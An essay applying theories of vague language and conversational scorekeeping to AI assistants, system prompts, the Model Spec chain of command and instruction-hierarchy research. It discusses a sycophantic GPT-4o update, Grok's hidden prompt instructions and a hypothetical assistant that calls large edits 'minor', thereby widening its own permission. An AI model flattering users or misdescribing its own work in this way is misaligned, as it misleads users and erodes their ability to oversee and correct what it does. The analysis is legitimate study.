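These tests don't cover vague standards. There is a right answer to whether the travel agent knows the date of the trip, but there may not be one to how many changed words count as minor. To test "minor" in a comparable way, a researcher could give a model the same request after two different conversations, one about a rough first draft and one about a colleague who is attached to her wording. If the model made smaller changes after the second, it would be keeping this part of the score in the functional sense,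 whatever it did or didn't believe.

Users, meanwhile, have to guess what a chatbot takes for granted. Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, had 32 Hungarian university students chat in English with BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, on three consecutive days. They inferred from the 96 transcripts what common ground the students assumed. The students assumed that BlenderBot knew facts, for instance about television series and cities, and that it understood greetings and small talk. Some also assumed a shared past. On the second day, nine students opened by referring to the day before, one with "Hi Blender, remember me?"

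Many students also expected BlenderBot to understand what they implied. One asked whether the cat had got its tongue, and BlenderBot replied that it was mad at its cat. Another said "I don't like stand up comedy" to change the subject, but BlenderBot kept asking about comedy and then recommended a comedian. BlenderBot also contradicted itself. In one conversation it said it disliked snakes, then that it loved them and kept several as pets, then that it disliked them again.

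Current assistants are far more capable than BlenderBot, so its lapses are weak evidence about them. The students' reactions are more likely to apply. One student gave up on irony and asked outright to change the subject. Others left when the bot contradicted itself or missed a hint, sometimes without saying what was wrong, and 68 of the 96 conversations ended without a goodbye. Those who left in frustration had stopped taking part, so their silence was hardly acceptance.

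### Who answers for a shift

Whether the assistant can assert anything may not matter for control over "minor". Suppose the assistant changes 60 words and reports "a few minor edits", and the user forwards the file to a colleague with the same description. The colleague looks through the changes and doesn't object. Because of the assistant's choice of words, sixty changed words now count as minor between two people who certainly have beliefs. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, holds a similar view on a larger scale, denying that chatbots are proper communicative agents but arguing that they gradually reshape the language in which users work out what they need and want.

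This is right as long as a person adopts the assistant's words. It doesn't cover an assistant that edits files overnight and writes reports nobody reads. The changes it treats as minor may grow from 20 words to 60 while no person's standard for "minor" changes. Whether a score has changed then depends on whether the assistant can keep one.

Even when people do take up the assistant's words, who keeps score affects who is responsible for the shift. If the user keeps score alone, the assistant has broken no agreement, and the user can blame only a poor tool, its maker or their own loose instruction. If the exchange is make-believe, a character can apologise, but that repairs nothing outside the game. If a company speaks through the assistant, the company agreed to make only minor edits and has to defend the 60 words as minor or admit that it broke the agreement.

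On the functional view, the assistant itself can get the score wrong, but that doesn't make it answerable for the mistake. Löhr quotes the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who point out that losing credibility isn't bad for chatbots like Google's LaMDA, since they have no interests of their own. A party with nothing to lose has no reason of its own to keep the standard where the user wanted it. A law could make somebody else answerable, and Löhr concedes that laws can fill responsibility gaps.

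The colleague is in a weaker position than the user on any of these accounts. According to Löhr, the responsibility that comes with speech is owed to particular people, and normally only the person addressed can hold the speaker to account. The assistant, or the company behind it, told only the user that the edits were minor. If the colleague later decides that 60 words were too many, the person she can hold to account in this way is the user, who passed the description on.

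## What system prompts and training settle before the user speaks

A chat with an AI system starts with a score that other people have already set, unlike a baseball game, which starts with no runs, strikes or outs. Before the user asks for "minor edits", training has disposed the model to treat some changes as minor, the AI developer has decided whose instructions take priority, and the deployer may have added its own definition of "minor".

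Two strangers also bring their own standards for what counts as "old" or "soon" to a first meeting, and neither can inspect the other's. But nobody designed those standards for the meeting, whereas companies choose some of a chat system's standards in advance and could tell users what they chose.

By the time the assistant writes its first reply, four layers are in place:

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can see it | Who can override it |
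|---|---|---|---|
| Trained dispositions | The AI developer, using other people's text and ratings | Nobody directly | The AI developer, by retraining; others in part, by instruction |
| The AI developer's rules | The AI developer | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | Depends on the rule |
| The deployer's system prompt | The deployer | The deployer, and often not the user | The deployer; the AI developer's higher rules |
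| The user's first message | The user | The user and usually the companies | The user, in a later message; the companies' higher instructions |

### Trained dispositions

A model learns the ordinary use of "minor" from training text written by an enormous number of people. The AI developer then trains it further to give some kinds of reply more often than others. Some developers publish a description of what they are aiming for. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document about the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. Anthropic uses this document in training and says that it directly shapes what Claude does, though Claude may not always live up to it.

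People have to learn from a model's behaviour how many changed words it treats as minor, because nobody can look inside the model and find out. An update can change that behaviour without anyone telling them. There may also be no single number, since the model may react differently to a poem and a contract.

OpenAI made a change of this kind on 25 April 2025, when it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them, praising bad business ideas and endorsing rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test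 scores and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

Words of praise are vague, and the update lowered the standard for applying them. The model might now call a plan "brilliant" that it would have called "reasonable" in March. In Lewis's examples, standards fall because somebody in the conversation says something that requires lower ones. Here they fell between conversations, and a user who relied on the old standard would have overestimated their own work. Users had supplied the thumb ratings, but each rating applied to one answer, and no user had agreed by rating it to lower the standard for everyone else.

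OpenAI's first remedy was to edit ChatGPT's system prompt, which took much less time than restoring the old model. The edit removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and added one against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". So a system prompt can partly correct a trained disposition, at least for a while, but it can also make one worse.

### The AI developer's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need to understand what people intend, as well as interpret their specific instructions. The new version is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling the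 first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach.

The Spec uses a "chain of command" to determine whose instructions count. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found the chain fundamentally unchanged, so the description in the previous version (OpenAI, 2025) still applies. Every instruction has a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. "Developer" means the deployer, and OpenAI reserves "system message" for text that it inserts itself, so a deployer's system prompt counts as a "developer message".

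Many of the rules in the Spec have a level too, which determines how they can change:

- Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are mostly prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophic harm.
- User-level principles, such as truthfulness and objectivity, hold until a user or deployer explicitly says otherwise.
- Guidelines cover matters like tone, and they can give way to a hint. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing lapses, although the user never mentioned swearing.

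The pirate example is accommodation almost exactly as Lewis described it. The request makes sense only if some swearing is acceptable, so swearing becomes acceptable. OpenAI has tried to prevent accommodation for user-level principles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that these principles "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible. The model's standard for "true" is not supposed to fall unnoticed, as the standard for "hexagonal" does after a remark about Italy. The new version applies the same idea to opinions. Newsroom America reports that a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not infer such a request from its guess about what the user would like to hear.

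OpenAI's 2025 text also says that the model should not let lower-level content influence how it interprets higher-level principles. If a root-level rule contains a vague word, a user cannot loosen the rule by using that word loosely for twenty messages. The model's own messages have no authority, so an assistant that calls a 60-word change "minor" has not given itself permission to make another. In this respect the model is like the slave in Lewis's example, whose words never change what he may do.

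In the October version, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, which matters for anyone who lets an assistant edit files. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the view that it makes no practical difference. On paper, a user can now explicitly switch the principle off. Deployers can also override user-level principles, so they can switch it off for users who don't know it exists.

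The October version also adds a section, "Consider context carefully", on how the model should handle earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, the model should not use information merely because it is available. It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should ask or state its assumption. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if the payee's bank details have changed.

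In another example, from Loupia's (2026) *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she was pregnant. She now wants a message asking her colleagues to change restaurants without mentioning the pregnancy. In Stalnaker's terms, the pregnancy may be common ground between her and ChatGPT but not between her and her colleagues, and the model has to keep the two separate.

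These rules for keeping score are sensible, but it is less clear how they apply to borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already settle the answers. The bill is surely an easy case, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. Sixty changed words in a colleague's report would be a harder and more useful example.

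### A definition the user never sees

The writing assistant described earlier changed 60 words under a hidden limit of 100 in the deployer's system prompt. The deployer may have had an innocent reason for the limit, perhaps that users of an earlier version complained that the assistant kept asking for permission.

The chain of command ranks conflicting instructions, but the instructions here don't conflict. The user permitted minor edits, the deployer defined what counts as minor, and the assistant obeyed both. An instruction from the user to "change no more than 20 words" wouldn't create a conflict either, because the assistant could follow it without violating the deployer's definition. The user could therefore avoid the effect of that definition with one short sentence, but doesn't know the definition exists.

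A hint is less reliable. If the user mentions that the colleague is attached to her wording, the assistant may infer that the user wants only light edits. But KIberblick reports that, under the new guidance, an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level, as the deployer's is here. The assistant can still follow the hint, because the deployer set a maximum and didn't require the assistant to reach it, so changing fifteen words would satisfy everyone. The risk is that the assistant assumes the definition has already settled how much it may change.

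The advice to ask when something is unclear may not help, because the word now has a numerical definition and is no longer unclear to the assistant. The definition removes the assistant's reason to ask without changing what the user expects.

The principle about side effects offers more protection. OpenAI wants its models to keep their actions proportionate to the task, prefer reversible steps and avoid bad surprises. A definition of "minor" doesn't explicitly override this principle. An assistant that followed it would keep a copy of the original and might begin by saying, "I'll treat anything under 100 changed words as minor," so the user could object to that threshold.

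Without that sentence, it is hard to see how the 100-word limit could be part of the score. Nobody objected to it, but only because the user never heard of it. Bob could work out from Alice's remark that she had a sister, but a user who reads "I'll make minor edits" can't work out that "minor" means up to 100 words. The user doesn't accept the limit, and the assistant has no reason to think otherwise, so the limit isn't common ground on Stalnaker's definition either.

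A defender of the deployer could reply that the user accepted the limit in a general way by choosing the product, as a guest accepts the rules of the house. This is reasonable for rules that a guest would expect or could ask about, but accepting the house rules does not mean agreeing that "borrow" means "keep". The reply becomes weaker as a hidden definition departs further from what users would expect. How far it departs can depend on the document, because 100 words is a much larger share of a two-page report than of a book.

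So it seems better to keep the hidden limit out of the score, even if doing so shifts some of the blame from the assistant to the deployer. But this makes what a party presupposes a less reliable guide to what the parties share. Lewis and Stalnaker can usually rely on that guide because people who talk to each other soon discover their differences, but a system prompt can keep a difference hidden for as long as the deployer likes.

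OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of the deployer's messages and that deployers may be unaware of OpenAI's own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which each company adds instructions without seeing the others', and perhaps nobody is well placed to know the full set. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal the instructions. The paper cites a system prompt that Microsoft suggested to its customers, which tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they "are confidential and permanent".

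### Grok's instructions

Three incidents in 2025 showed how much a few lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior. All three involved Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI both develops and deploys on the social network X.

In February, users who looked at Grok's reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

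In July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line and apologised. It blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The instructions it singled out included one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

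These instructions changed Grok's default assumptions about which sources to trust, which subjects were relevant and how much offence was acceptable. People noticed the May instruction quickly because it made Grok talk about South Africa when they had asked about something else. The February instruction was harder to spot because it affected only questions for which the missing sources mattered. Users found it by reading Grok's reasoning. A hidden definition of "minor" would be even harder to spot, because it would affect only requests for minor edits and would look like the assistant's own slightly generous reading of the word.

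### Where the same words stand

Experiments confirm that the position of information matters, as well as its content. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models using descriptions of the person the model was addressing, for instance that the person was a Christian. They put the description in the system prompt, put it in the user's message or left it out. The 50 descriptions covered ethnicity, politics, religion, health and similar categories, most of which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

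In one experiment, the models described different groups of people, and the researchers measured how positive or negative the descriptions were. All six models showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, and the gap was larger in larger models. In the other experiment, the models ranked which groups should receive a resource in 40 scenarios. Information in the system prompt could move the rankings further from the baseline than the same information from the user.

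The models are now old, and the experiments were about groups of people, not vague words. Still, the results give reason to doubt that "under 100 words is minor" would have the same effect on the writing assistant whether the deployer or the user wrote it. If the effect differs, a user can't find out what the hidden sentence does by typing it into the chat.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of refusals, is closer to the problem of vague standards. Its title states the finding in two terms from the study of perception. In a hearing test, response bias is how ready someone is to say "yes, I heard a tone", and discriminability is how well they can tell tones from silence. Applied to safety, the finding means that a system prompt mainly makes a model more or less ready to refuse, and does less to help it tell dangerous requests from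 harmless ones. This would be expected if the prompt raises or lowers the model's standard for what counts as "dangerous". Likewise, a deployer who wrote "be careful with other people's documents" might get fewer edits from the assistant without getting a better choice of edits.

The prompts in that study include instructions about priority in several wordings. One of the vaguest is "Respect the instruction hierarchy." Under a more explicit version, a model that can't resolve a conflict from the information it has should not comply with the lower-priority request, and should ask for clarification or state the limitation. This is useful when two instructions openly conflict, but it doesn't help a user whose request seems to agree with the deployer's definition.

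### Whether models keep to the order

The chain of command describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they may not follow it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from following a hierarchy of instructions, which means giving precedence to the right source when sources disagree. A model that is good at following instructions can still be poor at following the hierarchy.

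To measure how conflicting instructions affect a model's compliance, researchers have to separate that effect from ordinary failure. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this by giving a model the same task twice, first with only the higher-priority instruction and then with a lower-priority instruction that contradicts it. If the model does worse the second time, the conflict is the cause. The test covers conflicts between system prompts and users, system prompts and tool outputs, and users and tool outputs. It also varies the languages of the two instructions, which, as the title indicates, affects how well models follow the priority order. A deployer who writes a system prompt in English therefore can't assume that the model will follow it as reliably when a conflicting user instruction is in Hungarian as when it is in English.

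*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between the system prompt and the user and found no common pattern. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others an instruction's source made no difference. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size.

The same study also examined the internal activity of one of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, which usually followed the user over the system prompt. That activity contained a signal that showed which of the two the model would follow. When the researchers adjusted the activity, the rate at which the model followed the system prompt rose from about 13% to 53%, so the model had some internal way of settling the conflict. This part of the study covered only one model and four conflicts.

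The models that grade other models' answers have a similar weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user conflicted, these judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user and violated the system prompt. On examples from one earlier test with many such conflicts, most of the judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer that relied on such a judge in training could therefore teach a model to disregard the developer's own published order of priority.

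A deployer's rule may be there to protect the user or somebody else, though users might welcome a model that sides with them. A model that ignores the order of priority is also hard to predict, whichever party it favours. These results don't show whose meaning of "minor" would prevail. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tests conflicts over formatting, word choice and style, because a program can check those, and in each case the two parties openly ask for different things. When a definition is hidden from the user, the model has no conflict to settle. Larger models may then favour the deployer more, simply because they are better at applying definitions they are given.

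### A fixed frame and a fixed identity

The last of the four layers is the user's first message. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, argue that a prompt serves as both an utterance and a substitute for shared context. People who talk to each other build and adjust that context gradually. A user has to supply it alone and in advance, for instance by telling the model to be a historian of 18th-century trade who is addressing a high school student. They compare this user to a theatre director who sets the stage, the script and the delivery before the actor begins. In their view, the model then interprets everything that follows strictly within this frame, even if the user's goals change. A user who starts with climate policy and moves on to historical precedents risks derailing the conversation.

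They also argue that people adapt how they present themselves, while a model has a fixed identity that a company has given it through training and system prompts. A professor might joke with colleagues at a conference dinner and speak formally in a keynote. A model, in their view, applies the same broad norms everywhere, and users can't persuade it to adopt others. Their examples include a model that refuses to tell jokes and one that won't simplify a subject for children because it must be accurate. They say nobody can persuade a model to be sarcastic without a jailbreak, a trick that gets around its training.

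Much of this no longer fits. Current assistants can follow a change of subject, tell jokes, explain quantum physics to children and be sarcastic on request. Under the rules OpenAI described in March 2026, a user's request that the model "roast" them should generally override the default against abuse. The October version drops most of the detailed style guidance so that the model can adapt to each person's preferences. Under the chain of command, a later message from the user replaces their first message wherever the two conflict. The first message still tends to influence later replies, since OpenAI told the model in 2025 to assume, when in doubt, that earlier context is still relevant.

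A fixed frame describes the deployer's system prompt much better, since nothing the user says changes it. The professor's flexibility exists here too, in a sense, because the same model can be playful in one product and formal in another. But the deployer makes that choice.

Models also keep part of their fixed identity, since a user can't argue them out of a root-level rule, however good the argument. Sterken and Kirkpatrick see this as a loss, because people in conversation can persuade each other to adopt different norms. They suggest that models might propose and negotiate exceptions to their norms, though they expect AI safety experts to object. OpenAI wants these rules to hold because they would offer little protection if a dangerous user could argue the model out of them.

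The flattering version of GPT-4o is a reason for caution about flexibility in general. It adapted to its users too readily, which made it less useful to anyone who wanted to know whether their plan was good. Users need a model that adapts in some respects and stays firm in others. For the word "minor", that would mean following the user's standard once it becomes clear, and not lowering it just because the user seems to be in a good mood.

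Some of Sterken and Kirkpatrick's practical proposals are less dated than their examples. They want models to point out ambiguous instructions, confirm their assumptions and let users ask how the models understand the context. The October guidance asks for much of this. KIberblick reports that a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. If a deployer wants its prompt kept confidential, an assistant could refuse to quote it and still tell the user that it plans to change up to 100 words.

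### Publishing the presets

There are good reasons to settle some things before the user speaks. Setting a standard for every vague word in a request would take the user too long. OpenAI argues that defaults let people predict what a model will do without writing their own instructions. Presets can also protect users and others, as the extra safeguards for users under 18 are meant to do. Even the 100-word limit protects the user, by keeping the assistant from rewriting half the report.

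Companies can also publish their presets. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain and says that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. Because xAI was publishing Grok's prompts by July 2025, outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims and connect it to Grok's posts. They had needed to rely on Grok's reasoning to learn of the February instruction.

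However, what AI developers publish doesn't cover most deployers. OpenAI's promise to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour applies to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI encouraged businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but didn't require them to. It gave deployers wide latitude partly because it expected those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. Competition can't do much about a hidden definition, because customers can't see it to compare it with others. With a generous limit on edits, users would find more changes than they expected but wouldn't run into a restriction.

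Publishing a system prompt also doesn't make it common ground. If the writing assistant's deployer put its prompt on a website, a few users would read it, but the assistant would have no reason to assume that this user had. One sentence in the chat, just before the edit, would help the user more than a published prompt they never read.

Readers of a published rule learn its wording, but not how the AI system will interpret it. In July 2025, anyone could read that Grok's politically incorrect claims had to be "well substantiated", but they couldn't tell how much evidence Grok would treat as enough. The same is true of much of the Model Spec, which relies on words like "proportionate" and "costly". A number, such as 100 words, is more precise, though it suits some documents badly.

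A model's behaviour may also differ from the published rules. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI says such gaps can arise because training lags behind the text or teaches something that contradicts it, and because no training can cover every situation. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. In October 2026, it repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

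Finally, readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Neumann and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify this, and they want auditors to examine system prompts along with the models. An auditor examining the writing assistant's prompt would find the 100-word limit immediately, but would still have to test how the assistant applies it, for example whether it counts a deleted "not" as a minor edit.

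## How a remark moves a vague standard, and who objects

Suppose no system prompt defines "minor" and its upper limit could lie anywhere between 10 and 200 changed words. The user and the assistant can then settle the limit, or at least narrow the range, by talking. Lewis's rule of accommodation predicts that the standard will shift to suit a remark nobody challenges, but not how far.

### Narrowing the range

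In *The Dynamics of Vagueness* (2002), the linguist Chris Barker treats the context of a conversation as the set of possibilities that the parties haven't ruled out. Each possibility includes the facts and a threshold for every vague word. When the parties accept a remark, they discard the possibilities in which it is false.

In Barker's example, a guest at a party asks what counts as tall around here, and the host points at the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." Everyone can see how tall Feynman is, so they learn only that the threshold for "tall" is no higher than his height. If he is 181 cm tall and the possible thresholds were 178, 180, 182 and 184 cm, only 178 and 180 remain. Barker calls this sharpening. People who know that the threshold is 180 cm but have never seen Feynman learn about his height instead, and can rule out 177 and 179 cm. Usually people are unsure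 of both the threshold and the height, and the remark helps them narrow down both a little.

Suppose the assistant changes 60 words and reports "a few minor edits". The user has looked at the changes and doesn't object. The report is true only if the limit for a minor edit is at least 60 words, so the possible limits now run from 60 to 200. An edit of 60 words is minor by all of these limits, which makes it definitely minor in Barker's sense, whereas before the report only edits of up to ten words were definitely minor.

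Later remarks narrow the range further. If the assistant calls an 80-word change minor and the user accepts this, that rules out limits below 80 as well. The top of the range comes down only when someone says that a change is not minor. For example, if the assistant says that rewriting the summary would take 120 words and so wouldn't be a minor edit, that rules out every limit of 120 or more. But an assistant that only reports finished work, and always calls it minor, raises the bottom of the range without ever lowering the top.

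Exact figures don't have this effect. Barker points out that "Bill is six feet tall" reveals nothing about what counts as tall, and neither does "Bill is taller than Feynman". Likewise, an assistant that reports "I changed 60 words" gives the user more information than one that reports "a few minor edits", without proposing a standard.

The shift also applies only to comparable cases. Someone can say "Give this tall glass to that short basketball player" even though the player is far taller than the glass, because the glass is tall for a glass and the player is short for a basketball player. Barker concludes that speakers must track a separate standard for each kind of thing. So a user who accepts 60 changed words as minor in a long report hasn't agreed that 60 is minor in a one-page letter.

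Some complaints only sharpen a vague standard. Barker argues that "Feynman was stupid to dance like that" takes for granted that Feynman danced and adds no new fact about him, but only lowers the standard for what counts as stupid. "You were wrong to rewrite the summary" is the same kind of remark. The assistant can answer it without disputing that it rewrote the summary or challenging the user's usual standard. In Barker's example, a friend defends Feynman by explaining that his dancing is distracting a spy while the FBI closes in. The assistant might likewise explain that the old summary contradicted the report's results.

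### A user who has not looked

The shift to 60 depended on the user having seen the changes. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the limit is either 20 or 100 and the assistant has changed either 15 words or 60:

| Limit for "minor" | Words changed | Does "a few minor edits" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | Yes |
| 20 | 60 | No |
| 100 | 15 | Yes |
| 100 | 60 | Yes |

A user who has seen 60 changed words has already ruled out the rows with 15, so accepting the report leaves only the limit of 100. A user who hasn't opened the file still has three rows. If that user takes "minor" to mean up to 20 words, they will conclude that the assistant changed about 15. Their standard hasn't moved, but they now have a false belief about the file. But an assistant that treats silence as acceptance will conclude that the limit is 100, because it knows it changed 60 words.

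Suppose the user opens the file a week later and counts the changes. On Barker's account, it makes no difference whether the user learns the size of the edit before or after accepting the report, so the limit of 20 is now ruled out. The user would then have agreed to a limit of 100 without considering it. In practice, they would probably say the report was misleading and take back their acceptance. Barker's account doesn't cover this response, because it describes only how information accumulates, not how people revise what they have accepted.

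### When no limit fits

If the user said at the start that anything over 20 words is not minor, the limit for "minor" must be between 10 and 20 words. The assistant's report requires a limit of at least 60, so no limit fits both and revision is unavoidable.

Kyburg and Morreau (2000), in *Fitting Words*, propose a rule for such conflicts. In their main example, a farmer has two pigs in a pen, a runt and a rounder pig, Arnold, who isn't really fat. When the farmer says "The fat pig won a prize", his neighbour could object, but understands that he means Arnold and lets "fat" stretch to cover him. The farmer then moves Arnold in with two much fatter pigs and says, "The pig that isn't fat won a prize." The neighbour again understands that he means Arnold, and to accept the remark he has to drop the earlier verdict that Arnold is fat. He has no reason to drop anything else he has accepted, such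 as the claim that another pig has a curly tail.

Under Kyburg and Morreau's rule, the hearer starts with what the new remark conveys and adds every non-vague claim the parties have already accepted. The hearer then keeps as many of the older vague claims as possible without contradiction. The hearer drops only vague claims because the parties have just changed how they use a word, while the pigs and what anyone knows about them have stayed the same.

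The rule gives an unwelcome result when applied to the assistant's report that its edits were minor. If the user doesn't object to that remark, the rule keeps it, along with the fact that the assistant changed 60 words. The rule drops the user's earlier statement that anything over 20 words is not minor, because the truth of that statement depends on where one draws the line for "minor".

This does little harm in the farmyard, where it hardly matters what anyone calls Arnold as long as the neighbour knows which pig won. But a user who sets a limit of 20 words is trying to prevent this kind of stretching. They are fixing how the word will be used for the rest of the conversation, and it seems wrong to treat that as an ordinary remark that the next one can override.

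Users can protect the limit by wording it differently. "Change no more than 20 words" contains no vague word, so under Kyburg and Morreau's rule a later remark can't change it. The same is true of a statement that anything over 20 words is *definitely* not minor, because they treat claims about what is definitely so as not vague. If a pen holds three enormous pigs, all definitely fat, and the farmer mentions "the fat pig", the neighbour should wonder whether the farmer is mistaken or joking. A claim that a 60-word change was minor should puzzle the user in the same way. But Kyburg and Morreau set aside the fact that "definitely" is itself vague, so a plain number is safer.

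A hearer may also have several ways to accommodate a remark. If the 60 words are spread over six corrections of ten words each, the user can accept the report by applying the limit of 20 to each correction separately instead of raising the limit. Kyburg and Morreau think hearers prefer the change that stretches words least. They suggest that if nothing favours one change over another, perhaps no accommodation takes place, because the common ground can't change in a way that only one party can follow.

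The two accounts also differ on what the user gives up by accepting a 60-word edit. For Barker, such an edit becomes definitely minor for that conversation. For Kyburg and Morreau, Arnold remains a borderline case even while the farmer and his neighbour call him fat, and both know they could have refused to. Kyburg and Morreau's account seems closer to what a user does by letting one edit pass, because the user can be stricter about the next one without contradicting themselves.

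### Deciding where the line goes

In *Vagueness in Context*, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro (2006) gives a reason for allowing such changes of mind. He holds that a competent speaker can sometimes go either way on a borderline case without misusing the word or getting any fact wrong. Barker notes in *Negotiating Taste* that Shapiro thinks this variation continues even after speakers have fixed the comparison class, for instance by agreeing to talk only about edits to long reports. If so, a user who called a 60-word edit minor on Monday can withdraw that verdict on Tuesday without admitting a mistake.

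MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* describes vagueness as literally indecision about where to draw lines. On this view, a vague remark expresses both a belief about the world and a plan for where to draw the line. Someone who calls a 60-word change minor therefore describes the change and also expresses a plan for what counts as minor, and someone who accepts the remark takes on part of that plan.

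An example in MacFarlane's *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (2020) shows why he doesn't think speakers need a definite cutoff in mind. A chemist and a lab assistant are looking at a row of test tubes that range in height from 25 cm to 10 cm. If the chemist mentions "the tall test tube", the assistant can work out that this is the tallest one. But suppose the chemist says, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." If communication required the assistant to know exactly which claim the chemist had in mind, the assistant would have to know whether a 22 cm tube counts as tall. The assistant understands the warning well enough without knowing this.

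Many users who ask for minor edits are probably in the chemist's position. The user in the earlier example privately meant about 20 words, but a real user may never have thought about whether 60 would be too many.

This affects who should control the standard. Barker describes the parties as ignorant of the threshold, and if they are, they can learn it from anyone, including the assistant. If they are instead undecided, accepting "a few minor edits" helps to set the threshold, and it is fair to ask who was entitled to set it. Nobody needs a special right to decide who is tall at a party, but the right to decide what counts as a minor edit matters more because the decision affects what happens to somebody's work.

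### Whether standards resist loosening

Lewis thought that standards of precision rise more easily than they fall. A remark that requires lower standards will lower them if nobody objects, but it "may still seem imperfectly acceptable". Raising them can seem commendable even when it interferes with the conversation. Lewis illustrates this with the philosopher Peter Unger, who argued that hardly anything is flat. Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter than the pavement, and since nothing can be flatter than something flat, you have to concede that the pavement isn't flat. He can then make the same argument about your desk by finding something flatter. Lewis replies that Unger is changing the score, and that by the original standards the bumps in the pavement were too small to matter.

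If Lewis is right, this asymmetry gives the user some protection. A report that calls 60 changed words "minor" should sound slightly off even to a user who lets it pass, and the user should find it easy to reply that the changes weren't minor. But Lewis did not explain the asymmetry, so it is hard to know when to rely on it.

Bolinger and Sandgren argue in *Strictly Speaking* that standards resist loosening when the stricter standard is useful, and that strictness in itself has no special pull. In one of their examples, a hiker advises against drinking from a stagnant pool, and a companion named Peter objects that the wind is causing slight currents. The hiker can grant that Peter is right, strictly speaking, and still insist that the water is stagnant. Hikers need to know whether the water is safe to drink, and it becomes unsafe well before it stops moving altogether.

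On this view, a strict reading of "minor" is hard to loosen when the user needs the edits to stay small, for example because the colleague is attached to her wording. But a user who wants a rough draft to read well by morning may find a looser reading more useful, and then nothing keeps the standard strict. The colleague might still prefer the strict reading, but she isn't in the conversation to say so.

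Strictness can also work against the user. Suppose the user's instruction is "Ask me before any major change." If the assistant applies a demanding standard to "major", fewer changes count as major and it has to ask less often. If standards tended to rise, the assistant would then have more freedom.

### Widening a permission without granting one

In Lewis's account, only the master can extend a permission, and he has to say something to do so, but anyone can loosen a vague standard with a remark that nobody challenges. So a user's silence can't give the assistant a new permission, but it can let a remark loosen the meaning of a word.

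Lewis gives permissions and vagueness as separate examples and doesn't discuss a permission that contains a vague word. Combining the two rules seems to have the troubling consequence that an assistant can widen its own permission without saying anything about what is permitted. For example, a user says that the assistant may make minor edits. The assistant changes 60 words and calls the changes minor, and nobody objects. Changes of that size now count as minor, so it seems the assistant may make more of them.

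OpenAI's rule that a model's own messages carry no authority doesn't block this argument, because the chain of command ranks instructions and "a few minor edits" is a description.

The natural reply is that an instruction keeps the meaning its author gave it. Lewis judges a statement by the score when the speaker made it, and we should likewise read a user's Monday permission by Monday's standard for "minor", whatever the assistant calls minor on Tuesday. If the user said on Monday that the limit was 20 words, a later report can't make a 60-word change permitted. If the limit was never higher than 200 words, even a series of generous reports can't make a 300-word change permitted.

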